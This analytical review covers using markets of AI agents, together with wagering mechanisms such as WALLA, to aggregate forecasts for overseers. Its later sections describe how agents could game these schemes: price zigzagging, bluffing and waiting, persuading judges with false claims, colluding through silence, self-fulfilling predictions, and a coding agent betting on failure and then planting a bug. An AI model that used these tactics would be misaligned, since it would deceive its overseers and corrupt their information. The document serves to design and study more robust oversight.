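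Two simpler remedies were tested in the market. Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered ρ from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2%, compared with 70.4% for identical agents, but the margins of error exceed five points, so this difference is inconclusive. Running the copies at different temperatures, from 0.2 to 1.8, lowered ρ to 0.45, but accuracy fell to 66.0%.

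The temperature result shows why low correlation is a poor goal by itself. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowered Llama's ρ to 0.21, but it also lowered accuracy to 61.9%. In the extreme case, ten agents that toss coins have a correlation of zero and an effective number of ten, but their market is right only half the time. Agents need to differ in what they know or how they reason, and extra randomness doesn't create those differences.

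### Shared mistakes across companies

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, almost the same as Begin and colleagues found between much smaller models on another task. The nine votes were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6.

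The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, against 71.8% for its best member, and on two other sets of questions the best member was right more often than the majority. In a simulation where the judges' errors were independent, the panel scored about 94%. Giving more weight to the better judges closed little of the gap between the actual and simulated scores. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, so an overseer should not treat unanimity as proof. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included items on which people disagree.

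The errors of more capable models may overlap even more. Kim, Garg and colleagues analysed multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. The rate was higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. Part of the trend may arise because the questions that strong models still get wrong are more likely to have a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key. Whatever the cause, the trend is worrying for plans to have several leading models check one another.

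Some of the highest published correlations need more caution. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, against 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for every model, which raises the correlation even if their forecasts are unrelated. Two forecasters whose forecasts vary randomly and independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.2, would score about 0.86 on this measure if half the events happened. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) warns of a similar effect when researchers pool right and wrong answers to measure how far a model's repeated judgments agree.

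### Pooling forecasts from different models

Even modest differences between models can be useful. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined pairs of weaker forecasters from a set of 70, using weights learned from earlier questions. In 11 of 16 comparison groups, a weaker pair matched or beat the strongest single model. Adding more models did not consistently help, perhaps because the third and fourth mostly repeat the others' errors. Setting the weights also requires past questions with known outcomes, which an overseer may not have.

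Simple averages of models' forecasts seem to do less well. *ForecastGym* (2026) compared forecasts by Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The mean forecast of four models scored 0.219, the best single model scored 0.217, and the price in a real prediction market scored 0.176. Mixing the models' forecasts into the market price made it slightly worse. The gap was larger in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), where the average model forecast scored about twice as badly as a human market. The paper attributes the market's lead to traders who choose questions they know about, bet repeatedly, and respond to news and to one another.

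The models did not trade in either comparison. *Why Keep Your Doubts to Yourself?* (2026) reports gains of at most 8.5% from a market in which models that read images and text trade their uncertainty, but that market is meant to coordinate agents efficiently, not to price claims for an overseer.

### Copies that know different things

Identical copies can still gain from trading if each has different information. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* tested this in LMSR markets with three traders. In the easiest version, each trader knows a different one of three facts. Each fact is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and a share pays 1 if at least two are "yes".

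Suppose all three facts are "yes". The first trader knows one of them, so it should move the price to 0.75. The next trader can infer from this price that the first fact is a "yes", combine that with its own, and move the price to 1. No trader could have reached that answer alone, and it makes no difference that they are copies of the same model.

In the hardest version, each trader sees two of the three facts, and a share pays only if exactly two are "yes". If all three are "yes", each trader sees two "yes" facts and at first gives the share a 50% chance of paying. The first two to trade should therefore leave the price at 0.5. The third can work out that the share is worthless, but only by reasoning about how the others would have traded if they had seen different facts.

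The economist Spyros Galanis ran these markets with eight models in January 2026 and with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April. The table shows how often the final price came within 0.1 of the share's true value.

| Difficulty | Four most capable teams, January | Teams of newer models, April |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
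| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

Most of the teams consisted of three copies of one model, so these results are much more encouraging for same-model markets than those of the TruthfulQA experiment. But in the hardest version, two thirds of the newer models' markets still ended close to 0.5. That is safer than the confident errors common among the weaker January teams, but it gives an overseer no information. Teams with a wider spread of ability made fewer of the worst errors, but their typical market was no better. Only four of the twelve January teams were mixed, so this is a weak test of diversity.

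Shared reasoning does no harm when it is based on sound information. In the simulations of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices stayed closer to an asset's true value as traders from one model family replaced traders who bought and sold at random. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) ran markets with 20 identical copies of a model. According to Galanis, such traders kept prices near the asset's true value, whereas human traders usually produce bubbles.

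An overseer could try to make the copies differ in useful ways by giving each one separate documents or search results. For the medical question, one agent might read the trials and another the reports of side effects. However, Galanis told every trader which facts the others held, and together those facts settled the question. Agents reading medical research would have to guess what the others had found and how reliable it was, which would make it much harder to infer those findings from a price.

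## Can agents be made to stake more where they know more?

If only one of ten agents has read the medical trials, its forecast should count for more than the others'. But the overseer may not know which agent that is, and any agent that wants influence can claim to be confident. Wagering mechanisms address this by requiring agents to risk more to gain more influence. Each agent reports a forecast and the amount it wagers on it. The operator combines the forecasts, using the wagers as weights, and pays the agents once the outcome is known.

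Suppose three agents forecast 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and stake 0.20, 0.05 and nothing, respectively. Weighting each forecast by its stake gives a combined forecast of (0.20 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.6)/0.25 = 0.84, while equal weights would give 0.60. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) describes a market that combines forecasts this way, in which a client posts a forecasting task and pays for the combined answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) leaves open whether rational agents' wagers make better weights than equal ones. They should if each agent's best wager reflects how much it knows, and whether it does depends on the payout rule.

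### Why the older rule produces all-or-nothing bets

The standard design is the weighted-score mechanism, which Lambert and colleagues published in 2008. As *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (2018) explains, it rewards an agent according to its wager and its accuracy relative to the other agents. The agent receives

w × (s − the average score of all agents, weighted by their wagers),

where w is its wager and s is its score under a proper scoring rule. The average includes the agent's own score. If T is the total that the others stake and b is their weighted average score, the payout simplifies to

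[wT/(w + T)] × (s − b).

The fraction in front keeps growing with w. If T is 1 and the agent expects to beat the others by 0.2, a wager of 0.2 earns 0.033 on average, a wager of 1 earns 0.10 and a wager of 9 earns 0.18. The agent should therefore stake as much as the rules allow. If it expects to score worse than the others, every extra unit adds to its expected loss, so it should stake nothing. The wager therefore shows whether an agent expects to beat the others, but not by how much.

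The payouts also add up to zero, so the losers pay the winners and the operator pays nothing. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) points out that zero-sum payoffs discourage rational agents from taking part. A subsidy from the operator is one way to address this.

### Charging for large wagers

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, propose a family of mechanisms called WALLA. An agent receives

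w × (s − b − cw),

where the baseline b depends only on the other agents' forecasts and wagers, and c is a constant that the operator chooses. If A is the advantage s − b that the agent expects, its expected payout is wA − cw². The derivative with respect to w is A − 2cw, so the best wager is

w = A/(2c),

or zero if A is negative. At that wager the agent expects to earn A²/(4c).

For an advantage of 0.2 and a constant of 0.5, the best wager is 0.2 and the expected payout is 0.02:

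| Wager | Expected gain from the advantage | Charge | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.3 | 0.060 | 0.045 | 0.015 |
| 0.4 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.125 | −0.025 |

An agent does best by forecasting honestly, whatever the other agents do. Its forecast affects only its score, s, and a proper scoring rule makes s highest, on average, when the agent reports the probability it believes. This remains true if the agent changes its mind after seeing the other reports. The weighted-score mechanism doesn't guarantee this because its fraction depends on what the others stake. If they stake more when a claim is true, accuracy earns more in that case, so an agent gains by reporting a slightly higher probability than it believes.

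The wager is less dependable than the forecast because it rests on the agent's own estimate of its advantage. Luo and colleagues used a form of the Brier score that, for a yes-or-no claim, equals 1 − (1 − r)², where r is the probability given to the actual outcome. An agent that assigns a claim probability q expects to beat a fixed forecast of f by (q − f)². If it assigns 95% and all the others assign 50%, it expects an advantage of 0.45², or about 0.2. This expected advantage is never negative and grows with the disagreement, so an agent that ignores the chance that the others are better informed will stake most where it disagrees with them most. An agent will stake nothing only if it has learned that the others tend to do better on such questions.

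An agent can also contribute useful information without having an advantage over the others. Pooling forecasts from nine equally good agents with independent errors would improve accuracy a lot. But each agent expects to score no better than the others, so under the formula they all stake nothing, and the operator has no weights for combining their forecasts. Luo and colleagues discuss the risk that agents stop participating, and expect changes in models and questions to prevent it in practice.

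### Two baselines, and who covers the deficit

In WALLA I, the baseline is the weighted average of the other agents' scores. In WALLA II, it is the score of their weighted average forecast. Suppose two other agents stake equal amounts and forecast 0.2 and 0.8. One will score 0.36 and the other 0.96, so the WALLA I baseline is 0.66 whatever the outcome. An agent that knows nothing can report 0.5, score 0.75 and be certain of beating the baseline by 0.09. With a wager of 0.09, it makes a riskless profit of about 0.004. This is arbitrage, and the operator pays for it without getting any information. Under WALLA II, the baseline would be the score of a 0.5 forecast, which is also 0.75, so the profit disappears.

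WALLA II does not satisfy normality, the property that an agent should never expect to gain when another agent's forecast improves, judged by the first agent's own belief. Suppose an agent believes 0.5, a second agent forecasts 1, and a third forecasts 0 with twice the second agent's stake. The stake-weighted average of the others' forecasts is 0.33, and the first agent expects an advantage of 0.028. If the second agent moves to 0.5, its error no longer offsets the third agent's, so the average falls to 0.17 and the first agent's expected advantage rises to 0.111. The choice of mechanism therefore depends on whether the operator worries more about riskless profits or about agents that benefit from improvements in each other's forecasts.

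With either baseline, the payouts no longer sum to zero, and the operator covers any deficit. The operator can limit this loss in advance, as with the LMSR. If scores range from 0 to 1, the operator can lose at most 1/(4c) per question, however many agents take part and however much they stake. At c = 0.5, this limit is 0.5. Doubling c halves the limit but also halves every agent's best wager.

### Learning to wager from known answers

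Luo and colleagues tested the mechanism on four small models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, and two models adapted for medicine, Aloe 8B and BioMistral 7B. They left the models unchanged and added a small network to each. This network outputs a wager based on the model's internal state after the model has processed the question.

Each agent needs only its own payouts to train the network. The agent knows w and c, so it can use the payout on a question to calculate the advantage it had, and then the wager that would have been best. It never sees the other agents' forecasts or internal states, so this method would suit a market among competing companies.

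But the payouts come from answer keys. Training used 80% of each dataset, or about 30,000 questions from PubMedQA, which covers medical research, and about 146,000 from MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams. The people with the medical question have no comparable set of answered questions. They could train the wagers on other questions with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. Or they could pay by a rule that needs no answer key, but then agents would learn to stake where they do well under that rule.

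The training method also makes agents stake too much. Each target is the best wager in hindsight, which is zero when the agent did worse than the others. Suppose that on some kind of question an agent is ahead by 0.3 half the time and behind by 0.3 the other half. It has no advantage on average and should stake nothing. But at c = 0.5 its targets are 0.3 and 0, so the network learns to stake their average, 0.15, and loses about 0.011 per question. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method pushes wagers towards zero less strongly than the alternative, but say this encourages agents to keep participating.

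This may explain why all four models lost money on average on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, though for two of them the margin of error includes zero. The operator, who in theory might have to cover a deficit, would have gained about 0.02 per question.

### How much the wagers helped

The experiments covered three settings. In the first, every agent was a copy of the same model, and one copy, chosen at random for each question, received a relevant document. In the second, four different models answered without extra information. The third combined the two, and in one version another model received an irrelevant document.

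The table gives accuracy in percent. In central training, a network reads the internal states of all the models at once and learns the weights directly, so it has more information than any WALLA agent.

| Test | Best single model | Equal weights | WALLA I | Central training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, four copies of Aloe, one with the document | – | 71.66 | 87.00 | 87.76 |
| MedMCQA, four models | 79.77 | 76.45 | 81.17 | 82.66 |
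| MMLU, four models | 87.18 | 85.15 | 86.78 | 87.09 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science), four models | 90.43 | 87.39 | 89.89 | 90.35 |
| PubMedQA, four models, one with the document | – | 76.46 | 82.11 | 84.82 |
| The same, with an irrelevant document for another model | – | 74.60 | 81.15 | 84.38 |

WALLA I beat equal weights in every row. The gain was largest among the copies of Aloe, where a copy with the document was right 87.57% of the time and a copy without it 63.10%. Weighting by wagers recovered nearly all the value of the document, even though no one told the operator which copies had it. WALLA II gave similar results throughout.

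WALLA I beat the best single model by 1.4 points on MedMCQA but trailed it by about half a point on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, where an overseer could have done slightly better by using Gemma 2 alone. The wagers for ARC-Challenge came from training on MMLU, so they carried over to a new test, but Gemma 2 was the strongest model on both tests.

Luo and colleagues also measured whether the order of the wagers matched the order of the models' scores on each question. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation, was 0.24 on MedMCQA and 0.45 on both MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Two comparison methods each scored 0.28, 0.44 and 0.46 on these benchmarks, though they seem to have ranked the models in the same order on nearly every question. The agents in the second setting had apparently learned which models were better overall, but not much about which questions suited each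 model. The evidence that agents stake more where they know more comes mainly from the tests with private documents.

The paper's claim that WALLA matches central training is fair for most of these tests, but WALLA trails by about three points in the last two rows and also trails on a forecasting test called BayesX. BayesX is designed so that relevant evidence often moves the correct probability towards 50%, which makes the informed copy look less confident than the uninformed ones. With four copies, weighting by confidence left the combined forecast an average of 44 percentage points from the correct probability, compared with 33 for equal weights, 9 for WALLA I and 6 for central training. With 12 copies, WALLA I's average error grew to 24 points, while central training's rose to 8. The informed copy always staked the most, but the other 11 together must still have held about half the weight.

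In the last two rows of the table, correcting the models' over- or underconfidence raised WALLA I's accuracy to 86.18% and 87.19%. That correction also requires known answers, and the paper gives no figure for central training with corrected forecasts.

### Asking a model to bet

Training a wager network requires access to a model's internal state, which companies rarely give outsiders. Telling a model that it is gambling would be much simpler. Todasco (2025) tried this in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, using a fictitious currency called LLMCoin.

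Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, such as whether 9,835,109 is prime. Three other models, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, then predicted whether each answer would be right. They saw the questions and short descriptions of the six models, but not their names. The questions came in four rounds of 25, and the predictors learned the results after each round. In the control version, the prompt asked a "careful forecaster" to be accurate. In the betting version, it asked an "expert gambler" to build up a balance of 1,000,000 coins by staking between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. Each predictor completed each version three times, and together they made 5,400 predictions per version.

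Larger stakes went with higher accuracy:

| Stake in coins | Predictions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Todasco concludes that stakes provide a useful confidence signal, but some of the link between larger stakes and higher accuracy may reflect timing. The total staked in a round could not exceed the current balance, so the average stake in the first round was at most 6,667 coins. By the fourth round the average balance had reached 4.3 million, which allowed an average stake of almost 29,000. Accuracy rose over the same period from 75.3% to 87.2%, which roughly matches the difference in accuracy between the smallest stakes and those of 10,001 to 40,000. Only the very largest stakes were clearly more accurate than the last round as a whole. Comparing large and small stakes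 within each round would show how much of the signal remains once timing is accounted for.

The stakes may also reflect which model was answering more than which question it was answering. Four of the six models were right at least 90% of the time, and the other two were right 22% and 38% of the time. Anyone who always predicted success for the strong four and failure for the weak two would have been right 86% of the time, more often than the predictors in either version. Three of the nine betting runs scored exactly 88.0% in the third round and 89.3% in the fourth, as one would expect if the predictors in those runs had all adopted this rule.

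The payouts did not reward scaling stakes with confidence either. At even odds, a gambler who wants the highest expected balance should put 100,000 coins on each of its surest predictions until the money runs out, and the minimum on the rest. The same all-or-nothing logic applies in the weighted-score mechanism. The predictors mostly chose stakes in between, perhaps because they imitated cautious human gamblers. An overseer could still learn from these stakes, but the payouts give the predictors no incentive to keep choosing them.

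### Did the betting frame itself help?

The betting version was right 81.5% of the time and the control version 79.1%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.089). Accuracy rose by 12.0 points over the four rounds with betting and by 2.9 points without it, a statistically significant difference. But the betting runs began 4.1 points behind the control runs and finished 4.9 points ahead, so almost half of their extra improvement made up for their worse start.

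The two versions differed in the role, the goal and the running balance as well as the stakes, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. It also had no version that simply asked for a probability, so we don't know whether an overseer would learn anything from a stake that they wouldn't learn from a direct question.

Other evidence suggests that promising models money does little for their accuracy. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks from economics experiments, such as adding numbers and solving small sudokus. Promising payment for each correct answer had no detectable effect. But the models could not lose money and had no balance to track, so the result bears only indirectly on betting.

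Models prompted to choose stakes also differ in how closely those stakes follow their confidence. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading AI assistants forecast all 104 matches and bet up to $100 of virtual money on each. The correlation between stake and stated confidence was 0.85 for Grok, 0.54 for Gemini, 0.53 for ChatGPT and −0.20 for Claude. A negative correlation can be reasonable, because a bettor facing a bookmaker's odds should stake most where the odds look most wrong, which may be on an unlikely result. But Claude lost 18% of what it staked, largely on bets against the favourite. If an operator had weighted the forecasts by these stakes, Claude would have tended to have more influence where it was less confident, and Gemini, which staked an average of $84 per bet, would have had a lot of influence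 on almost every match.

Luo and colleagues suggest testing whether models with inaccessible internal states can use feedback in the prompt to learn to wager. Researchers could show a model its WALLA payout after each question, then compare its later stakes with what it says, when asked directly, about how likely it is to beat the other agents.

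## How can agents game such a market, and what limits them?

Payment rules influence an agent only through what it earns, so an agent that understands the rules may find ways to earn more without telling the overseer anything useful.

### Moving the price back and forth

Suppose a trader earns the distance it moves the price on each turn. Moving the price from 0.5 to 0.8, then to 0.4, then to 0.7 earns 1.0, while moving it straight from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.2. The overseer pays five times as much for the same forecast when the trader takes the longer route. Hubinger's procedure pays Adv in this way, so it needs an Adv that does not plan beyond its current argument.

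A logarithmic score that settles on the outcome removes the incentive. With b = 100, the three moves earn 47.0, −69.3 and 56.0 if the claim is true, for a total of about 34, the same as the direct move. If the claim is false, both routes lose about 51. The intermediate prices cancel out because each move adds the score of the new price and subtracts the score of the old one.

A developer without an answer key could instead settle Adv's score on the judge's final opinion. With b = 1 and a final opinion of 0.7, both routes would earn 0.082, so Adv would have less reason to zigzag. But it would have more reason to oversell, because it would earn 0.49 if it could bring the judge to 0.95.

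Moving the price directly and moving it by a detour are equally profitable only if nobody else trades in between. If other traders react to the intermediate prices, the detour can earn more, even in a market that settles on the truth.

### Bluffing and waiting

Suppose a trader in an LMSR market with b = 100 thinks that a claim is 30% likely, and the price is 0.5. Moving the price to 0.3 would earn an expected profit of 8.2. The trader could instead raise it to 0.6, at an expected loss of 10.2. If a second trader mistakes this for evidence that the claim is true and raises the price to 0.8, the first can lower it to 0.3 for an expected profit of 58.3. The bluff then earns an expected 48.1, mostly at the expense of the second trader, whose expected loss is 39.9.

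*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) analyses LMSR markets in which all the traders are rational and know that others may bluff. It finds that the outcome depends on how the traders' pieces of information are related.

In one example, a manufacturer has used either good or poor materials, and each customer knows only whether their own product broke in the first month. Each customer's experience is a separate clue about the quality of the materials. A clue loses value once others have traded on similar ones, so the only equilibrium is for every customer to bet honestly and immediately.

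Votes in an election, by contrast, are independent of one another and together determine the outcome. With this kind of information, betting honestly right away is not an equilibrium. If trading can continue indefinitely, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades.

A small example shows why. A drug will pass a review only if it works and is safe. Each has an independent 50% chance, so the price opens at 0.25. One agent knows whether the drug works, and another knows whether it is safe. The table gives average profits in this market and in one where two agents have separate clues about the same fact, and each clue is right 70% of the time.

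| What the two agents know | Average profit from trading first | Average profit from trading second |
|---|---|---|
| Separate clues about the same fact | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Whether the drug works, and whether it is safe | 21.6 | 34.7 |

If the agent that read the trials has the first and third turns, it should skip the first. The safety agent has only one turn, so its best strategy is to trade honestly. The trials agent can then combine both facts on the third turn and collect the larger profit. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) likewise explains bluffing by how such pieces of information complement each other.

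Gao, Zhang and Chen, in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, show that traders typically wait to reveal what they know when their information is independent and the order of turns is known. In every equilibrium, a trader whose last turn comes after another trader's reveals nothing until the other has finished trading. An overseer who checked the price early would therefore learn very little. A laboratory experiment by Jian and Sami, which Gao and colleagues review, confirmed the theory's predictions for human traders who knew the trading order in advance.

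Identical copies of a model with identical information have no reason to wait, because the first to trade takes the profit. Giving each copy different documents might reduce their shared errors, but it could also give them a reason to wait. Many AI markets will probably fall between the two cases that Chen and colleagues solved. Gao and colleagues show only that some of these intermediate markets have honest equilibria.

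The simplest remedy is to give each agent one turn, as Srinivasan and colleagues do in their self-resolving market, but then an agent cannot respond to anything it learns later. Chen and colleagues suggest reducing payments as trading goes on. If the third trade in the drug market paid only 40% as much, the trials agent would no longer gain by waiting. It would expect to earn 13.9 by waiting, while trading immediately would earn it 14.4 on average if the drug works and 28.8 if it doesn't.

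Discounting doesn't rule out every bluff. But Chen and colleagues prove that, in any equilibrium of their discounted two-player market with independent information, the gap between the price and the best possible forecast shrinks exponentially with the number of trades. The discount underpays agents who discover something important late.

### Persuading the judge

When payment depends on a judge's opinion, an agent has a reason to be persuasive whether or not it is right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current models are. AI systems and people argued for positions on British policy in typed conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes. The people they were trying to persuade rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

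The AI systems shifted these ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. They later practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had lied barely correlated (0.05) with how many of the partner's claims were false.

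These were one-sided conversations about political opinions, whereas in a market another agent can earn money by replying. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points five to ten months later, although an overseer would often have to decide much sooner. The results suggest that a judge cannot rely on noticing falsehoods without help, and that an agent paid to change opinions may learn to make many claims.

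Replies help only if the judge considers them. In Ofer's example, an argument persuades the judge to stop reading. In a blunter version in the comments on *AI safety via market making*, the judge reads "Run out of the room!" and obeys. Hubinger's payment rule makes such arguments especially profitable. M predicts the judge's final opinion, so a well-trained M will barely react to a lie that the next argument will expose, but will react fully to one that nobody gets the chance to answer.

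The operator can stop the judge from ending the discussion early by having software give a model judge every argument, or by refusing to accept a human judge's verdict until the judge has seen every argument. The judge may still not weigh the later arguments properly. To test this, the operator could show a second judge the same arguments in a different order and compare the verdicts.

In cross-examination, Adv questions a saved copy of the model that wrote an argument. This could help a judge who cannot spot lies, because an agent as capable as the liar searches for contradictions instead. But at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues measured, each AI reply contains nearly six checkable claims, and a questioner may have room to test only one or two.

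The judge could commit to ignoring an argument if any claim in it is exposed as a lie. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of exposure, the judge would ignore an argument with one claim 5% of the time and an argument with six claims 26% of the time, so padding an argument with doubtful claims would be risky. A length limit would also help, and Gho and colleagues already restrict their trader to one sentence. But either rule could lead the judge to reject a true conclusion that needs a long argument, and neither prevents an agent from choosing true facts that mislead.

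### Sharing the rewards of silence

Two debaters cannot raise their combined reward by cooperating, because one agent's win is the other's loss. The marginal value mechanism, which pays for each contribution after the discussion ends, lacks this protection. If the contributions are free, the rewards add up to the evaluator's final estimate of what all the information was worth. In the supplement example, agents earn a total of 0.044 if they reveal both the trial and its flaw, but 0.311 if they all keep quiet about the flaw.

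A second agent could earn 0.092 by exposing the flaw after the first has mentioned the trial. The first would therefore have to pay the second at least that much to stay silent, which it could easily afford. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh warn that any fixed number of agents may collude in this way. They expect to prevent this by letting the discussion continue as long as another agent expects to profit from replying.

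Any newcomer can expose the flaw alone, so the first agent would have to bribe each one separately. After paying two newcomers 0.092 each, the first agent keeps 0.128, which is still more than it would earn by telling the full story. After paying three, it keeps only 0.037, which is less than it would earn by telling the full story.

But this assumes each newcomer cares only about its own reward. The agents in this mechanism are copies of one model, and copies that care about their combined reward would stay silent even without a bribe. Isolating the copies would make deals harder, but they might still coordinate without messages, since each can guess what the others will do.

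Collusion does less harm in an LMSR market that settles on a known outcome. The traders' combined profit is the score of the final price minus the score of the opening price, so together they earn the most by making the final price as accurate as possible. Individual traders may still delay or bluff to get a larger share, which Chen and colleagues compare to bargaining over a surplus. The operator can worry less about collusion if no trader can influence the outcome or how the market settles.

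### Predictions that make themselves true

A forecast can be accurate because people believed it. Suppose the evidence alone would leave a judge at 0.30, but the judge trusts M so much that they would end at 0.95 if M predicted 0.95. M's expected loss is 0.61 if it predicts 0.30 and 0.20 if it predicts 0.95. Either prediction would be correct once M made it, but predicting 0.95 gives M a smaller loss because it makes the judge's opinion easier to predict. An M that takes its own influence into account will therefore choose 0.95, the misleading answer.

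Hubinger wants M to ignore this influence, and developers could encourage this by training M only on runs in which the judge has not seen its predictions. That fits the basic procedure, where the judge reads only arguments, but conflicts with the version for harder questions, where Adv quotes M's predictions and the judge relies on them. For that version, developers would have to rely on Hubinger's proposed check for far-sighted behaviour, which nobody has shown to work.

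Traders can also change the outcome they bet on. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) analyses a market with two traders who each vote on the outcome. If the second trader is unlikely to trade, the first trader predicts how the second will vote, and the price reflects the expected outcome. If the second is likely to trade, the first expects that they will collude and chooses a price that lets them split the profit.

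A coding agent that can bet on whether its own program will pass a test could bet on failure and then introduce a bug. The operator could let it buy only shares that pay if the program passes, so sabotage would cost it money. But the agent would then earn nothing for reporting a bug it had introduced by accident. Barring the agent from the market is safer, if other agents know enough to price its work.

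### Markets with mostly malicious agents

Begin and colleagues tested what happens when some agents try to push the market toward wrong answers. All ten agents were copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The malicious ones were told to identify the true answer and bet against it or, in a separate debate experiment, argue against it. A single honest agent without a market or debate answered 70.2% of the questions correctly.

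| Honest agents | Malicious agents | LMSR market | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% ± 5.2 | 74.0% ± 2.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% ± 6.7 | 67.3% ± 4.7 |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% ± 2.7 | 50.0% ± 11.3 |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% ± 5.7 | 44.0% ± 4.5 |

Debate did better than the market when honest agents were in the majority or equal in number to malicious ones, but the market did better when malicious agents were in a large majority. Begin and colleagues attribute debate's collapse to misleading arguments that spread faster than other agents can correct them.

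The market may have held up better because agents carried their winnings and losses from one question to the next. Agents that bet on wrong answers lost money, while an honest agent that was usually right could gain influence. But this depends on settling each question with an answer key before the next one, so an overseer without a key could not take money from malicious agents in this way.

The malicious agents may also have been bad at sabotage. If they had always given the opposite of an honest agent's answer, their errors would have been as correlated as the honest agents' errors, at about 0.70. The measured correlation was only 0.34, which suggests that the model often failed to follow its instructions. A more capable adversary could do more damage.

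The experiment does not show how much harm a single malicious agent causes, because the paper reports 67.6% accuracy both with one malicious agent and with ten honest agents, and does not say whether the two figures come from the same run. Accuracy with one malicious agent was 0.4 and 2.8 points lower than the other two all-honest results, 68.0% and 70.4%, but these differences are well within the margins of error.

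### Do attackers give up when the price is against them?

Overturning a confident price is expensive in an LMSR market, so an attacker might decide not to try. Begin and colleagues also tested a version of their experiment in which malicious agents skipped a trade if the price of the true answer was already above 0.65. With two honest agents and eight malicious ones, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2%, and the malicious agents skipped 46% of their trades. With one honest agent, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 75.2%.

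The paper describes the agents as declining these trades voluntarily, but the researchers' code imposed the rule. The model received the same malicious instructions as before, and the program cancelled its bet when the price passed the threshold. The experiment therefore shows what would happen if attackers stopped betting at that point, but not that they would choose to stop. An attacker with something to gain outside the market might keep betting.

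Because the rule depends on the price of the true answer, it may also help the market by protecting a correct price from attack while leaving a wrong price open to further trading. A malicious agent that mistakes the wrong answer for the truth and bets against it moves the price in the right direction. This could explain why both markets scored higher than a single honest agent's 70.2%, although with margins of error of 7.0 and 5.2 points, the difference could also be due to chance.

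Begin and colleagues call the result an upper bound because their agents are overconfident and bet heavily. One honest agent's opening bet at 95% confidence moves the price to 0.68, which keeps every attacker out. At 70% confidence, close to the agent's real accuracy, the same agent would move the price only to 0.59, and the attacks would continue.

The threshold itself mattered less, with accuracy staying between 71.6% and 77.2% for thresholds from 0.55 to 0.75. At 0.40, malicious agents skipped 87% of their trades. Begin and colleagues did not vary the market's depth or the agents' starting money, both of which affect how easily one honest trade can deter an attacker.

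### When manipulation attracts better information

A manipulator can also make a market more accurate. Begin and colleagues cite Hanson's 2009 argument that attempted manipulation creates liquidity for informed traders, giving them more opportunities to trade at a profit. Suppose the evidence supports a price of 0.7 and a manipulator raises it to 0.9. In an LMSR market with b = 100, the manipulator expects to lose 15.4, and whoever brings the price back to 0.7 expects to gain the same amount. An agent that must spend 10 to read the evidence now has a reason to do so, which it might not have had if the price already looked about right.

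The argument holds only if other traders suspect manipulation, can investigate it and have enough money to correct the price, and if the manipulator cannot influence the settlement. In Begin and colleagues' experiment, malicious agents without the skip rule made the market less accurate. But the honest agents had no documents to consult and could not pay for better information, so the experiment did not test the benefit Hanson describes.

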